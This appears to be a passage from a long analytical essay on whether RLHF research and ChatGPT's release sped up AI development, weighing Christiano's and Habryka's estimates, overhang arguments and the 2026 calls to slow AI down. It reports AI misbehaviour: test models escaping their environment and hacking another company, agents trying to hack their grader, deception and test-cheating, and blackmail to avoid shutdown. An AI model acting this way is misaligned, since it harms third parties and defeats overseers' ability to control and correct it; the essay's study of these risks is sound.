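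Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT had attracted was aimed much more directly at general AI than most investment, so he counted each dollar as three to five times as harmful. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and expected the extra money to lead to further investment.

| What caused the speed-up | Christiano's estimate | Habryka's estimate |
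|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | A few days | None given |
| RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT | None given | At least half of ChatGPT's effect, so 4–8 weeks or more |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano would put RLHF's contribution well below half, since he thought a ChatGPT trained on good dialogues instead would have had a very similar effect. If RLHF accounted for a tenth of his estimate of one to four weeks, that would be one to three days. Both men's figures for ChatGPT exclude any effect RLHF had on other products.

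### Why effects can add up to more than the total

Christiano later defended Habryka against a complaint about credit that Christiano himself had made. He pointed out that the effects of different causes do not have to add up to the total, but that their variances do if the causes are independent. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically differs from its average.

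He gave the example of investment with a standard deviation of $100 billion. A hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion, up or down. Added together, those effects come to $1,000 billion, but in any given year many of them cancel out. In billions of dollars, the variances add up exactly:

$$100 \times 10^2 = 10{,}000 = 100^2$$

Each cause accounts for 1% of the variance, although its effect is a tenth of the standard deviation.

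Habryka admitted that he had been thinking about the mathematics slightly wrongly. If his 50% variation is a standard deviation, it comes to $100–250 billion. If products explain half of the *variance*, a $10 billion effect accounts for 0.3–2% of their share, not 8–20%. So ChatGPT has to explain much less of the variance than he had thought for his estimate to be right. A $10 billion effect would fit easily within the variation, though this doesn't show that the effect was that large.

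The effects of individual causes can also add up to more than the total effect when the causes depend on one another. ChatGPT required both transformers and OpenAI, so each can be credited with all of ChatGPT's effect.

### Turning money into time

Neither man explained in detail how he turned dollars into weeks, but a simple model comes close to both answers. Suppose powerful AI arrives when investment reaches a certain level, and investment is multiplied by $G$ every year. A lasting increase of a fraction $p$ then brings that moment forward by

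$$\Delta t = \frac{\log(1+p)}{\log G}\ \text{years}$$

A given increase in investment saves less time when investment is already growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. It estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown faster, at roughly five times a year since 2020. The table uses both rates. Its last two rows multiply Habryka's 2–5% by four, the middle of his range for money aimed at general AI.

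| Lasting increase | Time saved if $G = 1.72$ | Time saved if $G = 5$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 13 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 33 days | 11 days |
| 8% | 52 days | 17 days |
| 20% | 123 days | 41 days |

Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks for a 2–5% increase falls within the range of the first two rows. With the multiplier and the slower growth rate, the model gives about 7 to 18 weeks, close to Habryka's 8 to 16. So the multiplier alone could explain most of the gap between the two estimates. Habryka called his view of how much different kinds of spending matter a random guess with huge uncertainty.

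The speedup also depends heavily on whether the increase in spending lasts. Suppose progress depends on all the money spent so far, and spending grows by 72% a year. The latest year then accounts for about 42% of the total, so spending 5% more in that year alone raises the total by about 2%, which puts progress two weeks ahead at first. Three years later, the total is five times as large, so the extra money is only 0.4% of it and the lead has shrunk to about three days. This fits Christiano's guess of less than a week for a one-year increase. Habryka expected the extra money to attract more money, in which case the lead would shrink less.

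The model leaves out the number of companies in the race, which worried Habryka more than the money did. Christiano also suggested that new people entering the field might matter more than the weeks of speedup.

### What the investment figures show

Later data support Habryka's total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in AI companies in 2023 at about $104 billion, almost exactly what he had guessed for new companies. That figure excludes what large companies spent on themselves. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $154 billion for capital spending that year by hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres.

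Together these come to $258 billion, and $10 billion is about 4% of that. The sum includes data centres that had nothing to do with AI and leaves out researchers' salaries. If the other commenter's $50 billion replaces the capital spending, the share rises to between 6% and 7%. Habryka's 2–5% was therefore about right or slightly low, though the data cannot show whether the extra investment was $10 billion.

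| Year | Money flowing into AI companies | Hyperscalers' capital spending |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | $253 billion | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $201 billion | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $253 billion | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $582 billion | $416 billion |

The middle column, from Stanford HAI, includes acquisitions and share offerings as well as private investment. Both measures fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and the boom came later. Hyperscalers' capital spending grew by about 28% a year from 2020 to 2022. If it had kept growing at that rate, they would have spent $798 billion from 2023 to 2025, compared with the $811 billion they actually spent.

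The AI boom may have added more than $13 billion, because growth during the pandemic may not have lasted without AI, and the totals don't show how companies changed what they were buying. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Companies seem to have moved money towards AI before they increased their total spending. That fits Habryka's claim that the money ChatGPT attracted was unusually focused on AI, but it doesn't show whether each dollar counted for three to five times as much.

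ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released only 15 weeks apart, so the timing of the spending boom does not separate their effects. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that spending had grown especially strongly since ChatGPT's launch. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* measures the same boom from the later release.

On Christiano's argument, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most those 15 weeks if GPT-4 would have drawn as much attention to AI. Powerful AI would then arrive less than 15 weeks sooner, because some progress, including GPT-4 itself, did not depend on the boom. Habryka's upper estimate of 16 weeks therefore holds only if ChatGPT made the boom larger as well as earlier, which is possible if GPT-4 would have reached far fewer people without a popular chatbot to put it in.

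Forum users had a similar argument about Anthropic. One guessed that it had shortened timelines by three to five months, mainly by causing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Another thought it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product earlier would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. The first replied that transformative AI would probably move forward by more than the release date did, because an early product attracts money and talent, and AI then speeds up AI research. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies that much of the head start disappears, while Habryka's figures imply that most of it remains or grows.

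Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, announced in January 2023, should not be counted as a result of ChatGPT. GeekWire reports, citing court documents, that the companies began negotiating it the previous summer, while OpenAI was still building the chatbot. According to notes by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI to reach $100 million in revenue to justify the next investment, which could be up to $10 billion. ChatGPT may have made the deal easier or larger, but Microsoft was already considering that sum.

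The race with Google also predated ChatGPT. In 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. That was one of his reasons for backing Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion. ChatGPT intensified a rivalry that had already led to large investments, so a simple comparison of spending before and after the release would overstate ChatGPT's effect.

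### Did RLHF lead to reasoning models?

Christiano and Habryka argued about money and attention in early 2023. Since late 2024, AI has also improved through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, a method central to reasoning models. Christiano wrote in his post that RLHF did not appear to increase the abilities that matter directly for risk, and that it sped up AI indirectly by making it more useful. That account is incomplete if companies used tools and staff from RLHF to build reasoning models.

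The methods are closely related. In the reward formula from the summarisation example, a developer can replace the reward model's score with one from a program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and keep the drift penalty as it was. The Allen Institute for AI described its method for the Tülu 3 models, released in November 2024, in similar terms, as RLHF with a checking program in place of the reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a simplified version of PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used for RLHF.

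Some of the people overlapped too. In 2023 a group at OpenAI that included Leike and Schulman collected human judgements of individual steps in maths solutions and trained a reward model on them. OpenAI later credited two others in the group, lead author Hunter Lightman and Karl Cobbe, among others, with foundational contributions to o1, its first reasoning model.

None of this shows that reasoning models needed RLHF. Schulman and his colleagues developed PPO for ordinary reinforcement learning, on simulated robots and games, before researchers used it for RLHF. DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, using automatic checks and no human comparisons, and it learned to reason well. But DeepSeek had trained earlier models on human preferences, so its engineers already had experience with reinforcement learning on language models. RLHF probably saved developers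 some work, but companies with strong reinforcement learning teams would have had good reason to try automatic checks without it.

A company that started late might also have caught up easily. OpenAI's chart for o1 shows accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising from about a third to two thirds as the computing used for reinforcement learning increased a hundredfold. Such increases were feasible at first because this training used so little computing compared with pretraining. By July 2025, ten months after OpenAI previewed o1, a chart from the AI company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A company that began a few months late could have made the small early increases quickly.

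But even a small speedup could matter compared with Christiano's estimate. Suppose the experience gained from RLHF brought reasoning models forward by a month, and a quarter of that lead lasted until powerful AI arrived. It would then have arrived about a week earlier, which is more than the few days he attributes to his own work and within his range for ChatGPT. The month and the quarter are invented, and the original researchers would be responsible for only part of the week, because others, including product teams, also developed RLHF.

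## Would a slower start have made AI safer?

The harm done by speeding up AI depends on how much time people lost and what they would have done with it. Christiano thinks a delay in the years around 2018 would have been worth very little. If he is right, even critics who estimate the speed-up correctly may overestimate the harm.

### Why an early delay might be worth little

If nobody had used RLHF in those years, language models would have kept improving but stayed awkward to use. Most people would therefore have gone on underestimating them, and less money would have gone into AI. Christiano expects that people would eventually have noticed their mistake, and that progress would then have been faster and more abrupt. This is an *overhang*, unused potential that builds up while progress is held back and can be released abruptly later. ChatGPT's reception may be a mild example, since by his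 account the public discovered several years of progress at once.

He makes a similar argument about money. If developers hold back their spending now, they can increase it very fast later because they start from a low base. He would much rather have the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. He does not explain the figures, but one possible reason is that after a $1 billion run succeeded, the company and its rivals could pay for one ten times as large almost at once. After a $10 billion run, the next tenfold increase would cost $100 billion, which few companies could raise quickly.

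His most important premise is that the great majority of effective safety research will happen when researchers have systems much closer to posing a risk, because those systems can show the interesting kinds of reward hacking and deception. He also says that not much was happening in any given week of 2018 to reduce the risk from AI. He therefore thinks that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no major harm and may even have been good.

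Christiano concludes that these effects cancel *most* of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF. He does not say that they cancel all of it. A simple model shows what that conclusion requires. Suppose that going without RLHF delays AI by $D$ months, and that faster progress later makes up a share $c$ of the delay. An early month is worth $v_e$ to safety, and each month lost in the catch-up is worth $v_l$. The net benefit of the delay is

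$$B = D\,(v_e - c\,v_l)$$

Suppose the delay is 12 months, developers later make up 9 of them, and each early month is worth 1. If the months lost in the catch-up are also worth 1 each, the net benefit is 12 − 9 = 3, so the catch-up cancels most of the delay's benefit, as Christiano says. But if the lost months come just before AI becomes dangerous and are worth 10 each, the result is 12 − 90 = −78, and the delay does harm. Taken at full strength, his premises would therefore support a stronger conclusion than his. His milder conclusion makes sense if developers would catch up mainly in the middle years, or would not make up much of the delay at the end.

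He also has a more intuitive objection. He compares withholding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. That might be acceptable for someone who only wants lower taxes, he says, but it is probably counterproductive for someone who wants taxes to do less harm to society. Similarly, keeping AI bad at doing what people want might make it less popular, but it would also leave people with worse AI.

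The analogy works against critics who mainly want AI to behave better, but less well against those who think the danger comes from having powerful AI too soon, however well it behaves. These critics are more like the campaigner who wants lower taxes, and Christiano concedes that the tactic might suit that campaigner.

### Would progress catch up?

The concern about overhangs was that chips would keep improving during a ban on AI progress, so developers could train much larger systems as soon as it ended. The best-known evidence against overhangs comes from other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examines several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where steady growth paused because of an outside cause, then rapidly returned to the old trend.

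The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 and did not resume in earnest until 1963. The war had produced jet engines, but they were not widely available to private buyers until after 1958. Once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite return to the earlier trend. The comparison with AI is also weak because so few people spent money on record attempts.

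AI Impacts gives several possible reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for example, and when they resumed, they faced stricter rules than before. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not return. And if AI developers stop buying chips, chipmakers have less reason to improve them. AI Impacts still considers an overhang plausible and worth worrying about, but not the most likely result of a pause.

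One reader of AI Impacts replied that AI may be unusual. Progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, but progress in AI may depend on computing power, which will get cheaper whether or not anybody pauses AI.

The absence of RLHF would have differed from a ban because any company could have adopted the method as soon as it saw the point, so the difficulty of repealing laws is irrelevant here. But without ChatGPT, companies would probably have ordered fewer AI chips, and so would have had less hardware available when they decided to use RLHF.

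*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post from August 2023, argues more generally that a pause would reduce investment in chips, data centres and research, and that fewer people would enter the field. These inputs are all bottlenecks, and some take years to clear. The author thinks the last stretch before superhuman AI might take a couple of years even without a pause. Much of that valuable time would be lost only if developers used up the overhang within months, which the author considers unlikely.

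The post also distinguishes the claim that a pause does harm from the claim that it helps less than it seems to. Christiano makes the second, milder claim, so showing that overhangs rarely make things worse doesn't refute him. The post's best argument for a pause is that it gains time if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it. This does little to help a critic of the early RLHF work, because nobody thinks dangerous AI was about to arrive in 2019.

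A commenter estimated the overhang from a three-year pause. Three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, would let a given sum buy 64 times as much computing. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and doubling the budget every year would contribute a factor of 8. Together, these would increase effective computing about 32,000 times.

That estimate is much too high. Nvidia took more than two years, not one, to replace the card the commenter started from. At that pace, hardware would improve by a factor of about 6 in three years. Using the same factor for algorithms and keeping the factor of 8 for budgets gives a jump of about 300. This is still very large, and it still assumes that budgets would grow as usual while nobody could use them for bigger models.

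Other commenters argued that any realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs. They said research on algorithms would continue, and chips would stay in demand because existing models were already useful. One of them expected such a pause to create 90% of the overhang problem. Going without RLHF would have resembled this partial pause, because developers would have kept building larger models and finding better ways to train them.

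Supporters of a halt reply instead that abrupt change is likely even without a delay. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that once a company finishes training a powerful system, the computers it used become free to run large numbers of copies, which might then discover better algorithms and chips.

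The possibility that AI systems will do AI research is a serious problem for Christiano's preference for expensive training runs. A company that has built enough data centres for a $10 billion run cannot easily multiply its spending, but it can run more copies of the resulting AI than a company that spent $1 billion on the same kind of hardware. If those copies can do AI research, high spending may speed up the last stage of AI development. His preference is therefore less convincing the more progress depends on research by AI systems rather than on money.

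### Competitors and regulation

Habryka worried more about the companies ChatGPT had brought into the race than about the weeks lost because of it. He thought Microsoft and Google were much less careful than the existing leaders of AI labs, who had had a lot of independence until then, though he did not mean this as praise for the labs. He also expected regulation to be much harder with both companies betting heavily on AI.

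Another commenter thought Microsoft and Google might support regulation that slowed everybody down, because large companies can afford costly rules that hamper smaller competitors, and this would protect their lead. The commenter also expected the sudden arrival of image generators and ChatGPT to frighten ordinary people, who would then support regulation and take the risks of human-level AI more seriously. This is one way an early awakening could reduce danger, as Christiano suggested.

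Christiano's argument depends heavily on what companies do later. If time is so valuable when dangerous AI is near, somebody has to be willing to slow down then. A month before he published his defence of RLHF, he discussed this with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour expected a race to the bottom. Christiano predicted that the main developers would put between 5% and 50% of their investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the risks were significant but subtle, he expected concern to delay AI by three to six months. In a typical scenario in which things go badly, he expected one to two years of delay, and he thought anything longer would be politically and institutionally hard.

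Alfour thought 1–5% was more likely and doubted that companies could turn even that into useful research. He also expected them to dismiss alarming lab demonstrations as artificial.

Christiano answered that companies kept going at full speed in 2022 because they believed, correctly, that existing systems posed extremely little risk, so nobody could have persuaded them otherwise. He expected better evidence later, perhaps tests showing that an AI had some real chance of seizing control, combined with small experiments in which a system behaved well until it could overpower its overseer. He thought this would be enough to persuade OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Google and Meta. But he worried that people might accept that the risk was real, find it hard to fix or measure, and delay only briefly.

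### What has happened since 2022

Spending has risen enormously, though less abruptly than one might expect from the overhang argument. The public discovered the technology within weeks, but capital spending by the largest data-centre companies did not rise sharply until 2024. This supports the sceptics who say that factories and data centres limit how quickly an overhang can be released.

The scale of spending also supports Christiano's point about starting from a high base. A tenfold increase on the 2025 figure of $416 billion would take annual spending above $4 trillion, more than an eighth of US output, so percentage growth in spending almost has to slow. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. If so, high spending has not guaranteed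 gradual progress.

Habryka was right that more competitors would appear. DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI both started in 2023, and Schulman's current company, Thinking Machines, started in 2025. Meta and Google also invested heavily. But the race is not equal. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that the others will find it hard to catch up. It is easier to imagine two leading companies agreeing to slow down than ten equal ones, but the two would still have to worry about those behind them.

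Safety research has also grown. Google now has a vice-president for AI safety and alignment, Meta has a director of alignment and risk, and outside groups such as METR test companies' most advanced models. METR began in 2022 as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. None of this existed in 2018, so he was right that little was going on then. It is harder to say whether safety's share of investment is closer to his prediction or Alfour's. Amodei says only that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks.

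Efforts to regulate AI have had both successes and setbacks since ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament added rules for general AI models to the EU's AI Act in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to such models. In California, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a 2024 safety bill for the most expensive models, and the governor vetoed it, much as Habryka would have predicted. The state passed a narrower law a year later. Without ChatGPT, neither California bill would probably have got that far.

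By 2026 the US government was also intervening directly. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had similar capabilities. The government could evidently still act despite the race, but these interventions came late and lasted weeks, whereas Christiano had hoped for a year or more.

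Public concern has not grown steadily either. The Center for AI Safety reported that a late 2025 open letter seeking a moratorium on superintelligence drew more than 50,000 signatures. Yet in a January 2026 essay described by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei complained that alarm had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and then given way to talk of opportunity, even though the real danger was by then considerably closer. Raising concern early does less good if people lose interest before the danger arrives.

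### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's systems. A week later, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on the pace of development (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN, 2026). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) also attributes the sudden support for a slowdown to unsettling leaps in AI's abilities that summer.

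*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter whose signatories include Amodei, Leike and Schulman, warns that automated AI research could move faster than people can understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

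Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and governments to seek cooperation with authoritarian states. He said that pacing does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he still called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

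Amodei has asked for a slowdown after helping to develop RLHF, which may look inconsistent. His explanation is close to Christiano's premise. He says that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

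The July incident also resembles the kind of evidence Christiano told Alfour to expect. Amodei describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. This was reward hacking outside the laboratory, and it helped change the minds of people who could slow AI down. A call for delay in 2026 therefore follows fairly naturally from the belief that extra time is more valuable late in AI's development than early on.

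That belief is convenient for people who helped to build the technology, and the comparison with bacteria goes too far. By 2023 researchers had already measured how models exploit a reward model and traced some of the models' flattery to human preferences. The belief is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's main defence of RLHF, that building and studying the simple version early taught researchers a lot. If work on weak models is nearly worthless, then much of the benefit he claims is too.

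He can resolve the difficulty by distinguishing the value of starting work early from the value of having extra time early on. Ten researchers given an extra year produce 120 person-months of work, which a thousand researchers could produce in under four days. A few people can therefore do valuable work early, even though delaying the whole world to give them more time would gain little. This answer works well for experiments but less well for theory, where a small group may need years to think and a larger group can't replace them.

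The argument is also less convincing for institutions. The letter's signatories say the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI. Treaties and ways to verify them take years to develop, and much of that work can be done without a dangerous AI to study. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to greet another tree. Institutions that slow need to start early, so time before the final stretch may be more useful to them than to alignment researchers.

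But institutions were unlikely to use that time while nobody was paying attention. For them, the time that matters runs from when the public starts paying attention to when dangerous AI arrives. If GPT-4 would have drawn the same attention without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT drew it 15 weeks earlier. Christiano estimates that ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by only one to four weeks, so institutions gained 11 to 14 weeks in which they knew there was a problem. On Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks, they gained at most seven weeks and may have lost one.

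Competition between developers could have a larger effect. Suppose developers and governments could agree on a one-year slowdown late in AI development. If the competition that ChatGPT intensified reduced the chance of such an agreement by 2 to 8 percentage points, the expected loss would be about one to four weeks, as large as Christiano's whole estimate of the speed-up from ChatGPT. He also considers these late weeks the most valuable. If growing public awareness of AI raised the chance of agreement by the same amount, the expected gain would be equal.

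The response to Amodei's September essay does not settle which way the effect goes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed with him and that OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators. But Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Amodei says that by November the White House had backed steps similar to his plan for evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures could support a slowdown later, but neither requires companies to slow down.

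## What costs do the defenders admit, and has any of them changed position?

Christiano stands behind his early research, and Leike has described newer methods as a continuation of it. Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026, but he was not apologising for RLHF. All three have nevertheless admitted costs, and a remark by Amodei about why OpenAI built larger models may weaken the defence more than anything Christiano conceded.

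### Christiano's written qualifications

Christiano defended RLHF in a January 2023 post, but he qualified that defence in the comments and in a later footnote. In the comments, he wrote that the big argument for harm concerns "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models, not the RLHF stuff". He did not explain the argument, but it is easy to reconstruct. RLHF makes an existing model easier to use, whereas the people who trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed the whole industry how much more a larger model could do. Anyone who worries mainly about the speed of AI progress should therefore worry more about the larger models than about RLHF. This argument removes some of the blame from RLHF but not from its originators, because several of them, including Christiano, also worked on language models.

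He also wrote that it would be reasonable to think that releasing ChatGPT was "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", though he did not say that he shared this view. This concession is about the company, which he had left almost two years before the release.

The footnote comes closer to correcting the post, which had played down RLHF's importance to companies' revenue. Beside his estimate of a few days, Christiano wrote that "in some sense this is a big acceleration" and that it was wrong to dismiss it as unimportant. A few days is a lot for one person to cause, though very little compared with the decades that AI has taken. He changed the tone of his claim more than its substance, since he went on to say that an earlier awakening was not a major cost.

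He was less confident about newer work on RLHF. He expected it to keep making AI more useful and so to attract the same objections, and he thought only "tentatively" that it did more good than harm. Part of his case for the early work was that companies could not yet make much money from it, which was no longer true by 2023. He therefore wanted new projects to address particular failures, for example by training a model to answer correctly even when human judges cannot easily check its answers, or by finding cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

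### His answer to Patel

In an October 2023 interview, Patel asked Christiano whether inventing RLHF had been worth it. Christiano defended the work but made a large concession about misuse.

They had already discussed whether Vladimir Putin or the Chinese government could use a published alignment method. Christiano thought they could, because such methods are "super universally applicable". He saw AI as including both what systems can do and the means of getting them to do what people want. Better alignment therefore helps make AI work, which in his view makes an AI takeover less likely but adds to the other harms that working AI can do. For example, a dictator today depends on the cooperation of many people, but with powerful, obedient AI, machines could carry out one person's orders.

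Christiano also agreed that badly aligned AI gives people some protection, because they would not build systems that were too unreliable. He called this a buffer between society and malicious uses of AI. However, he thought that neglecting alignment had some of the largest downsides of any way to keep the buffer, and that it would be much better not to have the computing power or the powerful AI at all. He said it would be "crazy" to give up alignment before giving up those.

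That is good advice for a government, which can restrict chips. It is less helpful to a researcher in 2018 who had no such power and was deciding whether to work on RLHF.

He thinks that whether alignment research does more good than harm depends on how one weighs AI takeover against the other dangers. He worries about takeover enough to think the research worthwhile. But he said that for someone who thinks AI is bad on balance even apart from takeover, alignment work can easily do more harm than good. He thus accepts much of Nielsen's objection that controlling AI does not make people safe from what AI makes possible. They differ mainly over how much weight to give each danger.

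Christiano thought slowing AI overall would be "great", but he considered the case against ChatGPT's publicity more mixed, because governments and the public had begun to prepare much faster after the release. He was glad that the policy discussions were happening then and not a year later, when less time would have been left before the arrival of AI that might kill everyone. He still guessed that the publicity had done more harm than good, though he did not think this was very clear.

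This is slightly less favourable than the footnote to his post, but the footnote is about the world in 2018, so the difference is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

Overall, Christiano defended alignment work, saying it would significantly reduce the risk of takeover before it sped up AI by a year. Patel was puzzled, because one reason to want slower AI is that it leaves more time for alignment, yet alignment work speeds AI up. Christiano answered that if time for alignment were the only reason to want slower AI, alignment research could never be harmful on balance. It could be harmful only if other things, such as new policies or better preparation for authoritarian misuse, were also making the world safer in the meantime.

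This is true of alignment research as a whole, because extra time for alignment doesn't help if nobody works on it, but it isn't true of every project. Suppose a project saves alignment researchers one week of work but brings dangerous AI forward by four weeks. Counting only time, they are three weeks worse off. So the general argument cannot show that RLHF was worthwhile without an estimate of what RLHF itself contributed.

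Christiano also said the balance changes over time. In 2023 he thought a ten-year pause in both capabilities and alignment research would be quite good, and much better than a pause two years earlier, because the world now had policies to debate and institutions to build. This supports his view that speeding AI up in 2018 did little harm. It also means that people who made AI more useful in 2023 had more to justify than he did, even if they used the same method.

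Later in the interview, Patel cited RLHF as an example of theory that had reached millions of users, and asked how to find more problems like it. Christiano replied that RLHF is very simple and that he had pretty much expected it to happen at some point, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". He said his current theoretical research was unusual enough that others might not do it even if it was a good idea.

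He added that building RLHF had taught him more about what can work in machine learning, but had not given him much "deep expertise or deep wisdom" about closing the gap between theory and practice. He may have been modest, but the remark weakens one of the benefits he claimed in his post, that taking ideas from theory to practice builds expertise alignment researchers will need.

His interview with TIME the same year is mostly descriptive. He called RLHF "a very early and natural step" towards a plausible solution to alignment, and said he had joined OpenAI partly because experimental alignment research was not well developed and he could help start it. He did not discuss any harm from RLHF. He came closest to criticising AI companies when he said that they would need outside pressure to adopt responsible policies, and that it would help to have people who were not seen as "lab partisans".

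### Leike: new methods and a new employer

Leike has been more definite than Christiano about the method's limits. In July 2023, when he was planning to hand much of alignment research to AI, he told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that if AI systems did the work of millions of people, people could not read it all and give detailed feedback, and would miss important bugs if they tried. For a superintelligence, he wanted more confidence than experiments could give, perhaps from a learning algorithm with mathematical guarantees, though he did not know what was possible. He did not suggest that building RLHF had been a mistake.

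He also addressed the worry that such automation would help the people making AI more capable. The alignment community is much smaller, he said, so if both groups benefit equally, alignment gains more. That is true if each group gains the same number of automated researchers, but not if AI raises everyone's productivity by the same factor. If 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities, adding 1,000 automated researchers to each group would take alignment from a tenth of the size of the other group to more than half. Making every researcher ten times as productive would leave it at a tenth.

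OpenAI announced Leike's Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lawfare quotes his complaint that the team had been "struggling for compute" to do its research. OpenAI then dissolved the team. By August, several of its former members, including Jeffrey Wu and Collin Burns, had also left the company, according to Fortune (2024).

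Leike's complaint was about how OpenAI used its money and attention. He did not blame RLHF for the shiny products, although it had helped to make them. But his resignation is awkward for the argument that a low alignment tax protects the public. He had once thought a company could accept a high alignment tax on automated alignment research. OpenAI had promised his team plenty of computing power for such research, but by his account he still had to struggle for it. A company may use RLHF eagerly because customers like the result, then hesitate to pay for research that those customers will never notice.

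Leike resigned from OpenAI but did not conclude that safety researchers should avoid AI companies. He told OpenAI's remaining staff that he was counting on them to change its culture, and he joined Anthropic, where he did similar work.

Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, was his most optimistic yet. Early in 2025 he had worried that reinforcement learning was producing agents that deceived people and cheated on tests, and had written an internal memo at Anthropic about it. He now said the memo had not aged well. Tests in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving showed large improvements over six months. Anthropic had also added some examples, prompts and reward-model data to its training to reduce the kind of misbehaviour that includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of that misbehaviour in its tests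 fell to essentially zero. This is some support for the method, since the remedies included both imitation and learned rewards. But Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and Leike called them very imperfect.

He admitted less progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, such as judging which research idea is promising. Anthropic had focused its scalable-oversight research on these tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress, and did not really know why. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for did not benefit from reasoning. Christiano had defended RLHF as the first step towards this kind of work, and years later one of RLHF's leading researchers was still unable to solve an important part of it.

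Leike thinks researchers may be able to get around the problem, for instance by letting models try many ideas and then replicate the most interesting results. A reader objected that if closely related models do most of the research, they may share subtle errors of judgement, with nobody independent to catch them. The objection is a good one, because repeating an experiment will not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

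Leike, whose job is to train Claude to be good, also conceded that models are easy to corrupt for the same reason they are easy to improve. He wrote that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. Christiano made the same point about the basket.

Six months after the essay, Leike signed the letter asking for ways to pace AI development. This did not reverse his position, since he had already warned in January that as AI automated its own research, there might not be much time left to learn how to align a superintelligence. But he had become more willing to ask publicly for more time.

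### Amodei: RLHF as a reason to build larger models

Amodei's website describes him as a co-inventor of RLHF and says he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. It lists both as achievements and mentions no drawbacks.

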